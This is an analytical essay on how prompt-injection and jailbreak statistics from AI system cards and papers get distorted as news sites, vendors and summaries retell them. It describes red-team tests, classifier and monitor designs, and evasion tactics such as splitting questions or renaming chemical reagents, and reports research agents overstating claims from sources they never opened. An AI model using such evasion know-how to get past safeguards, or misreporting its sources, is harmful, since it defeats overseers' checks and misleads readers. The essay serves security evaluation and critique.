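The finance sites mainly changed the rate with safeguards on. Miller (2026) explains the 31.5% to cryptocurrency investors in *Understanding the Implications of AI Browser Agent Hijacking Rates*, an article on the investment site Value the Markets. Miller makes clear that the safeguards were off and that the rate refers to attempts, but never names Opus 4.8, referring only to Anthropic's "newest AI browser agent".

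Miller cites "subsequent testing" of Opus 4.5 to show what the safeguards achieve. The attack success rate in that testing fell to about 1%, which Miller calculates as an improvement of about 97%. The testing predates the Opus 4.8 card by six months. PYMNTS covered it in November 2025, and its *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* also gave the rate as 1%. Anthropic's published chart shows 1.4%, in a test where an automated attacker had 100 attempts per environment and could adapt to the model.

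The 97% therefore compares Opus 4.8, tested without safeguards on one set of attacks, with Opus 4.5, tested with safeguards on another. Within each test, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8, a reduction of about 98%, and from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5, a reduction of a little over 80%. Miller's result is close to the Opus 4.8 reduction only by coincidence.

Miller at least named Opus 4.5, but ThreatCluster's *Kucoin Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Browser Agent Faces 31.5% Hijack Rate Pre-Safeguards*, a short item on a site that gathers security news, does not. It reports that "post-safeguard testing" reduced the rate for the Opus 4.8 agent to about 1%. This attributes the older model's result to the newer one, and nothing in the text would make a reader suspicious. ThreatCluster may have taken the number from Miller or from another article, since its headline begins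 with the name of KuCoin, a cryptocurrency exchange.

ThreatCluster also wrote that nearly a third of attacks succeeded when the model was "exposed to the web without defenses". The model was tested in 129 environments containing attacks that people had selected. The resulting rate doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed in ordinary browsing sessions, because most web pages contain no attack.

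Miller wrote a second article for Value the Markets on the same day. Its opening paragraph gives 31.5% as the success rate for hijacking Opus 4.8 through prompt injection, without mentioning a browser. A company planning to use the model for coding could take that as its own risk, although the single-attempt rate in Anthropic's coding test was much lower. Both articles apply the figure to the cryptocurrency industry, and the first mentions trading bots and automated portfolio managers, which the browser test did not cover.

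The table below shows what happened to each condition of the 31.5% figure, along with the matching rate with safeguards on.

| Condition | Anthropic | VentureBeat | AgentShield | Miller | ThreatCluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.8 | Kept | Kept | Missing | Kept |
| Safeguards | Off | Kept | Off at first, on in the last lines | Kept | Kept |
| Reasoning | On | Kept | Kept | Missing | Missing |
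| Unit | Share of attempts | Kept | Missing | Kept | Kept |
| Attempts | 10 per environment | Kept | 1, 10 and 100, from another test | Missing | Missing |
| Test set | 129 web environments | Kept | Kept | Missing | "The web" |
| Attacker | Red-teamers who had targeted Opus 4.7 | "Adapted in real time" | "Adaptive attacker" | Missing | Missing |
| Judge | A program | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
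| Rate with safeguards on | 0.5% | Kept | Kept | About 1%, from Opus 4.5 | About 1%, given as Opus 4.8's |

The missing entries are easier to deal with than the wrong ones. A security manager who reads Miller's article can see that it doesn't give the number of attempts, and can look it up. AgentShield's grid appears to give that number, so the manager has no obvious reason to check.

Some errors make Opus 4.8 look worse and others make it look better. The 1% figure is twice the actual rate with safeguards on, while the claim about a real-time attacker makes the model look stronger than the test can show.

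### Zero successes against Opus 5

Eight weeks later, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, 2026, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in any of the browser test's 129 environments when a feature called auto mode was on. The Decoder wrote in its headline that the model "may have solved browser-based prompt injection".

Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, has two layers. The first uses probes, detectors that inspect what the agent reads and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. The second is a classifier that checks what the agent is about to do and blocks dangerous actions. An attack has to get past both layers to succeed.

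Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork with auto mode and then without any safeguards. The results with reasoning on were:

| Model | No safeguards: successful attempts | No safeguards: environments broken | Auto mode: environments broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
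| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

The zero is mostly due to auto mode. Attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 environments without safeguards, but with auto mode on, they succeeded in none against Mythos 5 and only one against Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, Opus 5 is still much more robust than Opus 4.8 (3.70% compared with 31.5%), and Sonnet 5 did even better, but the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is a separate and less dramatic finding.

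The table leaves out a configuration that some customers use, Cowork with the probes but without auto mode. Anthropic explains that it excluded this setup to compare the bare model with its safest configuration. The success rate for those users is probably between 0% and 3.70%, but the card doesn't include it. A buyer who sees only the 0% could easily apply it to an installation with auto mode off.

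The source of the attacks is also harder to establish than it was in the May card. In the browser section of the July card, Anthropic attributes them to professional red-teamers but doesn't repeat its warning that they had targeted Opus 4.7. The results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical in the two cards, which strongly suggests that Anthropic used the same attacks. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic confirms that the 0% figure came from attacks carried over from an older model.

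Without that warning, the introduction to this group of tests is misleading. It describes a deliberately generous threat model in which the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and has many attempts at each. This fits the coding and computer-use tests, which allowed 200 attempts, much better than the browser test, which allowed ten. A reporter who relied on the July card alone could reasonably conclude that people had spent weeks trying to break Opus 5 in a browser. The condition was missing from the original document, so even a careful reporter could not have passed it on.

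The 0% figure means that auto mode stopped a set of strong attacks that had worked on earlier models. The card does not indicate that anyone revised those attacks to get past auto mode, as a determined attacker would try to do. Anthropic warns that tests based on known attacks can create a false sense of security. When Opus 5 was released, Anthropic was still setting up the model's live bug bounty.

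Even without a better attacker, zero successes in 129 environments are consistent with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar environments, by the formula for clean results. It takes little to change a zero, as the figures for Opus 4.8 show. Anthropic reported no successes in May with reasoning off and safeguards on, and one success in 1,290 attempts in July with auto mode on.

With reasoning on, the protected rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5% in May and 0.08% in July. The May card labels the configuration only "with safeguards", while the July card specifies auto mode, so the protections may have differed. Both figures are accurate for their own tests, but they seem to contradict each other when quoted without the date and the name of the safeguards.

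### Coverage of the zero

The Decoder gave several of these conditions in the body of its article, which is considerably more cautious than the headline. It explained that the 0% figure holds only with auto mode on, described the two layers, and reported the 3.7% rate without them. It also noted that Sonnet 5 does better than Opus 5 on its own, and mentioned OpenAI's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

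The article's order could still mislead a hurried reader. The headline credits Opus 5, and the first paragraph gives the zero across 129 scenarios without mentioning auto mode. The second paragraph corrects this. The article never mentions the ten attempts or the source of the attacks, and those omissions matter more because the headline suggests the problem may be solved.

The headline does limit the claim to browsers. In the same card's coding test, Gray Swan's tool broke 4 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with the probes on. In the computer-use test, it broke 1 of 14, with or without the probes. Anthropic didn't report either test with auto mode on, so these results can't show whether the full set of safeguards would have stopped the attacks.

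A later retelling kept the most important condition. Aviatrix, a security vendor, wrote in a summary that the 0% came from internal tests across 129 browser scenarios with auto mode enabled. That sentence is more precise than The Decoder's headline, even though Aviatrix cited another website instead of the system card and its version was probably at least two steps from the original. But Aviatrix also called Opus 5 a leader in security resilience, which credits the model for a result that Mythos 5 matched despite being far weaker without safeguards.

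### The current models

Both browser figures now describe older models. Anthropic released the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and states in its summary that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. That comparison includes no rate, so a reader who needs a number has to look at the individual tests and their conditions.

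Anthropic's newest card, from November 2026, covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos has the more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The card's prompt injection section is the place to look for a current figure for either product. The 31.5% figure is for a model that Anthropic has since upgraded twice, to Opus 5 and then to Opus 5.5.

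## Courses and summaries: the "95% of jailbreaks blocked" figure

Other sites changed the browser figures within days. Anthropic's claim to block 95% of jailbreaks dates from early 2025, so people have had much longer to shorten it. The claim concerns safeguards called Constitutional Classifiers. One classifier checks each prompt, and another checks the response as the model writes it and can stop it partway. To train them, Anthropic's researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generates examples from it. The list permits recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas.

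Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, aimed to stop *universal jailbreaks*, which are single methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in one field. They reasoned that making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and that a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. A jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful to that person.

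### Two tests and a public challenge

The researchers first had people attack a prototype. They invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and 183 actively took part over two months. Participants tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for up to $15,000 per jailbreak. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the usual "over 3,000 hours" is cautious. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model.

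The prototype was impractical as a product because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic describes the prototype's compute use as high but gives no figure in its announcement.

The later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. Its test used software, with no live attackers, to combine known jailbreak techniques, ciphers, translations and rewordings into a large set of prompts, all aimed at ten questions. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not statistically significant, and required 23.7% more computation.

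Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, reports 10,000 prompts. The paper reports 5,681 prompts that used techniques held out of the classifiers' training. The larger number may include prompts that used techniques included in that training.

Anthropic then opened a chemical-weapons version to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have updated a live product.

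| | Prototype | Later version | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 183 active participants | Fixed set of generated prompts | 339 participants |
| Attack budget | Over 3,000 hours | 10,000 prompts | About 3,700 hours |
| Subject | CBRN weapons, ten questions | Chemical weapons, ten questions | Chemical weapons, eight questions |
| Success | One method answers all ten questions | One prompt gets a harmful answer | One method answers all eight questions |
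| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One universal jailbreak |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | Up 0.38 percentage points | Not given |

### How the tests merge

The 95% comes from an automated test and the 3,000 hours from a human one, but the two are easily combined into a claim like "the system blocked 95% of jailbreaks in 3,000 hours of testing". NeuronFeed, a site that publishes short items about AI, correctly credits the percentage to 10,000 synthetic prompts and the hours to a prototype. But it opens with the 95% and then describes the prototype test under the heading "Red team testing validates robustness". A reader could easily conclude that the 183 people who attacked the prototype had confirmed the 95%, which was measured on a different system.

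The paper's full title can lead readers to the same mistake because it links "Thousands of Hours of Red Teaming" to Constitutional Classifiers in general. But the abstract specifies that the hours were spent on "an early classifier-guarded LLM" and that the automated results came from "enhanced classifiers".

No tested system matches the merged claim, which combines withstanding 3,000 hours of attack with refusing hardly any ordinary requests. The prototype withstood the attacks but refused 44% of traffic. The version with the 0.38-point increase in refusals covered only one kind of weapon. When the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. That version did better than the prototype against a sample of the prompts participants had written to attack the prototype, but the researchers warn that the participants had never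 targeted the new version.

Summaries also tend to shorten "universal jailbreaks" to "jailbreaks", which makes the defence sound perfect in the human test. Participants extracted some harmful information from the prototype, succeeding on the easiest of the ten questions in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in four. Anthropic's chart of the public challenge shows 339 people passing the first question and four passing the eighth.

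The restriction to chemical weapons disappears even earlier, in Anthropic's post, which doesn't mention it when describing the automated test. A writer who relied on the post had no way to keep it. NeuronFeed, for example, applies the 95% to "jailbreak attempts against its Claude AI models". The researchers trained these classifiers to detect chemical-weapons content, so that description might wrongly reassure a company worried about phishing emails or malware.

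### Two meanings of 14%

A summary that gives the improvement as "14% to 0.5%" also uses real numbers from the paper, but they come from a different measurement. The researchers ran a random 10% of the queries from the human test against several configurations. About 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

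In the automated test, by contrast, 14% is the share of prompts that the unguarded model *blocked*. The two results are also easy to confuse because their relative reductions are similar, at 96% and 95%. But the 0.5% figure comes from the prototype, so a summary that pairs it with the 0.38-point rise in refusals is again combining results from two systems.

The starting rate of 14% is also a poor guide to how vulnerable the model was. Only about 16% of these queries succeeded even against a model with no safety training. The researchers think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so the answers often lacked the harmful details the judge checked for.

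The 95% figure also has two meanings. In 2025, Anthropic used it for the share of all attempts that the guarded model refused. In its 2026 post about the next generation of classifiers, Anthropic used it for the share of attacks blocked among those that might otherwise have got past the model's own training. Out of 10,000 prompts, 8,600 would have succeeded without classifiers and 440 succeeded with them. The guarded model therefore blocked 95.6% of all the prompts and, assuming the 440 would also have succeeded without classifiers, 94.9% of the 8,600. The two percentages are close only because the unguarded model blocked so few prompts. For the "14% to 0.5%" result, the same calculations give 99.5% and 96%.

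### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads each response together with its prompt. Attackers had beaten the earlier design by splitting a question into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". In the new system, a probe that needs little compute reads the model's internal activity and sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier.

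Cunningham and colleagues now report, as their main result, the number of *high-risk vulnerabilities* per query submitted by human attackers, instead of a percentage of jailbreaks blocked. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic |
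|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is about 0.0005%, so a careless writer could report that Anthropic now blocks 99.9995% of jailbreaks. That would be wrong, because an attack that got answers to five questions doesn't count as a vulnerability. The denominator also includes every failed query, and people may submit many while developing a single attack. The 4.4% figure from 2025 has a different unit, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the defence improved.

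The table suggests that the final system is stronger than the earlier design, but the evidence is thin. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities occurred independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounty partway through the series.

Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the final system depends on counting only jailbreaks that get answers to all eight questions. A footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk vulnerability got answers to at least six of the eight, so it would arguably qualify under that definition. The result also depends on who is attacking. Participants in the bounty program found no universal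 jailbreak in the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Sharma and colleagues reported a 0.38-point *increase* in refusals, which Cunningham and colleagues call a refusal rate of 0.38%. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% with that figure and announces an 87% drop, but the drop is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% in the Cunningham paper's own table. Anthropic's 2026 post also mentions one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers, found in "a bug bounty program". This presumably means the public challenge, since the prototype's bug bounty found none. However, four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the table's first row produced answers to all eight questions.

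### Courses

Few openly available AI safety courses, security courses or vendor academies appear to quote the 95% figure, so there is little direct evidence of which of its conditions teachers mention when they cite it.

A teacher working from the paper's abstract would learn that the red-teaming hours were spent on an early system and that the testers were looking for universal jailbreaks. The abstract doesn't mention the 44% refusal rate or the restriction to chemical weapons. It also predates the public challenge, whose results Anthropic added to its blog post on February 13, 2025. Course notes written before then could accurately reflect everything Anthropic had published and still omit the universal jailbreak found in the challenge.

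The main conditions would fit on a slide: "In early 2025, classifiers for chemical weapons content cut the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In a later public challenge, one person or team found a universal jailbreak."

### When a language model writes the summary

Many students and teachers now ask language models to summarise papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how well ten models preserve the limits of a finding. They collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts from science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles, and checked whether each summary stated its conclusions more broadly than the original.

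They looked for three changes of wording. A summary might drop the group that was studied, so that a result about certain patients became one about patients in general. It might also change a finding from past to present tense, or turn a description into a recommendation. NeuronFeed's opening, whether written by a person or a model, makes the first two changes. It turns the result of a past test on ten chemical-weapons questions into a claim that a system "blocks 95% of jailbreak attempts".

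Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. The comparison with human writers covered only the 600 article summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Experts had summarised the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These three models' odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high as the experts'.

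The 4.85 figure is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean the models produced 4.85 times as many broad summaries. For example, 20% of the medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. That is a little over three times the share, but more than seven times the odds.

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9. DeepSeek's share of broad summaries rose from 46% to 87%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. Overall, none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why the instruction backfired, but they suggest it may resemble the way people who try not to think of something end up thinking of it more.

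Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad the claims were but didn't assess whether the evidence justified the wider conclusions, which may still be true. Their human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists, so the gap might be smaller if the comparison were with press officers or marketing staff.

Retellings of this study also lost some of its conditions. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison with experts used only 600 summaries and did not include Llama. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press release from Peters's own university, Utrecht, reports that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% comes from one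 model, LLaMA 3.3, with the prompt that asked for accuracy, and it counts summaries whose conclusions were broader than those of the original texts.

### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the study exactly on newer models. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest test. It examined long reports that AI agents had written from many sources, and scored how far each main claim went beyond the documents cited in the report. On one set of questions, the share of materially overstated claims ranged from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The share for Claude Opus 5.5 was about 52%, so the good results for Claude in 2025 may not carry over to this kind of work. A language model did the scoring, and a human checker agreed with only 62% of its flags for material overstatement, so the true shares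 may be lower.

The agents often hadn't read their sources. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on search results. Giving it the full documents and telling it to match each claim to the evidence cut its share of overstated claims from 61% to 25%. The instructions alone cut that share to 44%. An agent that never opened the paper behind the 95% figure would probably miss the 44% refusal rate, which appears in the description of the prototype but not in the abstract.

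Some recent models make the opposite error. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to withstand peer review. From GPT-5.5 onwards, OpenAI's models added clearly more qualifications than the original authors had, counting only those that the supplied text did not support. Asking for scientific accuracy had a similar effect, but asking for polished prose did not. Two doctoral students checked some of GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers. They found that when the model withdrew a claim, the original authors had usually overstated it, but most of the added qualifications were redundant.

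Liao and colleagues found that models revising a paragraph sometimes limited a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. Summarising a paper is a different task, but the same qualification would be a problem there too. A summary that limited the 95% figure this way would look careful, but it wouldn't tell a buyer that the test covered only chemical weapons.

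## Sales material and buyers' scoring sheets

A vendor quotes a robustness figure to support a sale, and the buyer's staff may then convert it into points on a scoring sheet. Even a correctly copied figure can lose its meaning if someone changes its scale or puts it next to a figure from a different test.

### Robustness scores and success rates

In April 2026, OpenAI reported a prompt injection score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, where 1 is perfect. The test used known attacks hidden in the output of connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email. Anthropic reports the share of attacks that succeed, so a buyer comparing the two labs might subtract OpenAI's score from 1 to get a success rate of 3.7%. This assumes the score is the share of attacks resisted, which OpenAI's two-sentence description doesn't confirm. The description also omits the number of attacks, the number of attempts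 and the judge.

In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz restated the score as 96.3% and complained that OpenAI hadn't said exactly what it was measuring. GPT-5.4 had scored 99.8% on the same test, and Mowshowitz considered that far too high for a realistic test.

OpenAI's later results support that suspicion. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) adds stronger attacks on web search and function calling, in which a model runs outside tools. GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 on connectors but only 0.697 on the stronger attacks. On Anthropic's scale, those scores would be attack success rates of 0.2% and 30.3%.

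The July card also lists GPT-5.5's connectors score as 1.000 instead of 0.963. OpenAI explains that results for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the launch values. The implied attack success rate fell from 3.7% to less than 0.05%, although the change looks slight on a robustness scale. GPT-5.5 has no score for the stronger attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update for the version in ChatGPT, mentions the stronger attacks in its text, but its table includes only the connectors result, again 1.000.

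The security vendor NeuralTrust reported the two July scores for GPT-5.6 Sol separately, 1.000 for connectors and 0.910 for function calling. It presented the difference as a drop in robustness in the setting "where agents actually operate". But OpenAI had both changed the setting and made the attacks stronger, so the scores can't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

OpenAI has also published results on the opposite scale, as attack success rates. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August update reported that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic adds that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

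In October, the figures reported for GPT-6 Sol were again robustness scores. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Bao gives 99.99% for a test of whether the model keeps to its higher-priority instructions and 97.13% for indirect prompt injection. Bao attributes both figures to OpenAI's system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, put scores of 99.99% and 97.13% in a headline without giving the attacker, the number of attempts or the test set. The 97.13% came from another company's blog. Cross treats the "2.86-point gap" between the scores as the important finding. The corresponding attack success rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect attacks succeeded almost 300 times as often as the attacks behind the 99.99% score. Because 99.99% is rounded, the true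 ratio could be between about 190 and 570.

Converting the scale also doesn't correct for differences between the attackers. Bao reports that the GPT-6 tests used GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks. OpenAI says it had already trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections from GPT-Red, which made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. A good score against GPT-Red may therefore be weak evidence of resistance to an unfamiliar attacker. In Anthropic's coding test, by contrast, Gray Swan had trained its attack tool on the same scenarios used in the test.

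### A filter's result and a model's result

Meta offers LlamaFirewall, a set of filters that developers can add to an AI agent. Two of them are PromptGuard 2, a classifier, and AlignmentCheck, which audits the agent. VentureBeat reports that together they cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and banking tasks, from 17.6% to 1.75%.

Out of 1,000 such attacks, the agent would resist 824 without help, the filters would stop about 158 more, and 17 or 18 would succeed. A salesperson could say that the filters stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, or that the protected agent resists 98% of all attacks. Both would be correct for this agent and these attacks, but a buyer with a different model can't expect either result. A stronger model might already resist most of the attacks that the filters catch, so the filters would add little protection.

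AgentDojo is older than LlamaFirewall, so its standard attacks weren't written to get past LlamaFirewall's filters. When NIST's staff developed new attacks for one agent on AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81%. An attacker who studied LlamaFirewall's filters might also raise its 1.75% attack success rate.

VentureBeat's comparison grid puts Meta's two rates in the same row as the headline figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The article warns that Meta's numbers measure the guardrails, not the model, but a buyer who copies only the row will miss this.

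### The Opus 4.6 figures, six months later

WorkOS's *AI agent governance*, published on August 6, 2026, used two figures from Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, attacks never succeeded, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. In a test where the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. WorkOS, which was promoting a product that restricts what agents can do, explained the gap in one sentence: "Only the available actions changed."

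The post gives the model's name, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards. It doesn't mention that Anthropic had since released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Its explanation also overlooks other differences between the tests. VentureBeat reported in its own article on Opus 4.6 that the model used extended thinking in the graphical test, but didn't say whether it did so in the coding test. The tests also used different scenarios. The 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 cases out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use test, while its later coding test had 40. If the February graphical test also had 14, each case was worth about seven percentage points.

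WorkOS argues that the coding environment was safe because even a fully persuaded model could do little damage there. An attack success rate of zero can't establish this, because a model that ignored the attacker and one that obeyed but lacked the tools would both score zero. Anthropic's May card, published ten weeks before WorkOS made this argument, is strong evidence against it. In that card, a better-trained version of Gray Swan's attack tool broke more than half of the coding scenarios against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so the agents there clearly had the means to do what the attacker wanted. The zero for Opus 4.6 probably had more to do with a weaker attacker.

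The post's title goes further, claiming that prompt injection "depends on the surface, not the model". In Anthropic's browser test, which used the same surface for every model, attack success rates without safeguards ranged from 0.93% for Sonnet 5 to 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

WorkOS's practical advice is better than its reading of the data. It recommends restricting an agent's permissions, which can prevent damage even after an attack on the model has succeeded. WorkOS acknowledges that an agent whose job is to send email needs the same permission an attacker would abuse, and it cites a benchmark in which such restrictions worked in two coding tasks but blocked nothing in the other settings.

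### Attacks blocked and work blocked

WorkOS also tried four prompt injections against its own product, which denied all of them. It calls this a small trial, not a benchmark. One of the rules forbids any agent to mark a task as done, so it stops every attack that tries to do so, along with every agent that has finished its task. This does no harm if a company wants people to close tasks anyway. For other companies, the rule has a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

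A claim about blocked attacks always needs a figure for how much harmless use is blocked too. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI states that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those for previous models. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can create friction for harmless users, but gives no figure for this in that summary. Safeguards that blocked ten times more of everything would also fit the description. In an extreme case, Anthropic's prototype classifiers withstood months of attack but refused about 44% of traffic.

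An F1 score like AgentShield's accounts for false alarms, but it also depends on the share of test items that are attacks. Suppose a detector catches 92% of attacks and wrongly flags 8% of harmless documents. On a test set that is half attacks, its F1 is 0.92. If a customer runs it on a million documents, 100 of which contain attacks, it catches 92 attacks and flags about 80,000 harmless documents, or roughly 870 false alarms for each attack it catches. Staff would probably switch it off or stop reading the alerts.

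### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

A buyer can avoid some of these problems by using one tester's results for every model. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI for the network equipment company Cisco. Each model received 2,006 single prompts designed to make it misbehave. A separate multi-turn test included 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models. In this test, an attacker could revise its approach, for example by rephrasing a refused request or adopting a persona.

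The table ranks nine of the models by single-turn attack success rate. The single-turn rates for the three Amazon Nova models are their multi-turn rates minus the published changes.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
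| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |

Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest attack success rate of the 15 models in the single-turn test but the lowest in the multi-turn test. Gemini 3 Pro resisted single prompts much better than any Nova model but did much worse than all of them in conversation. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the multi-turn rate for Grok 4.1 Fast, so even a buyer who has chosen that model needs to know which setting a figure refers to.

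Nova 2 Lite's first place may be due to chance. If the attacks were divided equally, each model faced about 466 of them, and at that sample size the difference between 7.89% and 11.16% isn't statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that Nova 2 Lite did far worse than Opus 4.5 against single prompts and about as well in conversation.

The results for the Nova models also suggest that the two tests differ in more than the number of turns. An attacker who can keep trying should do at least as well as one with a single prompt, yet the success rates for all three models were 26 to 35 percentage points lower in the multi-turn test. Conley and Chang selected many prompts because they were difficult, and the two tests appear to cover different mixtures of subjects. Conley and Chang say their comparison locates risk but doesn't establish its causes. The paper's subtitle describes frontier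 closed models that "collapse" under repeated pressure. That description fits Gemini 3 Pro well, but the Nova models resisted repeated attempts better than single prompts.

The columns also use different units. The single-turn rate is calculated per prompt, while the multi-turn rate is calculated per attack, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation. Opus 4.5's multi-turn rate of 11.16% comes to about 52 successes in roughly 97 conversations. Depending on how those successes were distributed, the attacker could have succeeded in as few as 11 conversations or as many as 52.

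"Multi-turn" isn't a standard condition either. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo measured a jailbreak success rate of 4.3% for GPT-5.2 at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang measured almost the same single-turn rate for that model, 4.74%, but a multi-turn rate of 23.50%. Either multi-turn figure would be a valid answer to a questionnaire that asks only for a "multi-turn success rate".

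Conley and Chang suggest that buyers either require vendors to disclose both rates or commission independent multi-turn tests. Cisco would benefit if buyers followed this advice, because it sells AI testing and protection through its AI Defense product. The advice is still reasonable, given how much the order of the models changed. They also propose that organisations review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which is harder to justify. This rule would flag Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, but not Claude Opus 4.6, whose multi-turn rate of 16.20% was about twice as high. Nova 2 Lite's gap was large only because the model did so badly against single prompts.

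All the rates are for models without the filters and system prompts that finished products normally include, so a bank buying a customer-service assistant built on GPT-5.4 can't use the 24.68% as an estimate for that assistant.

### DeepSeek R1 and the 100%

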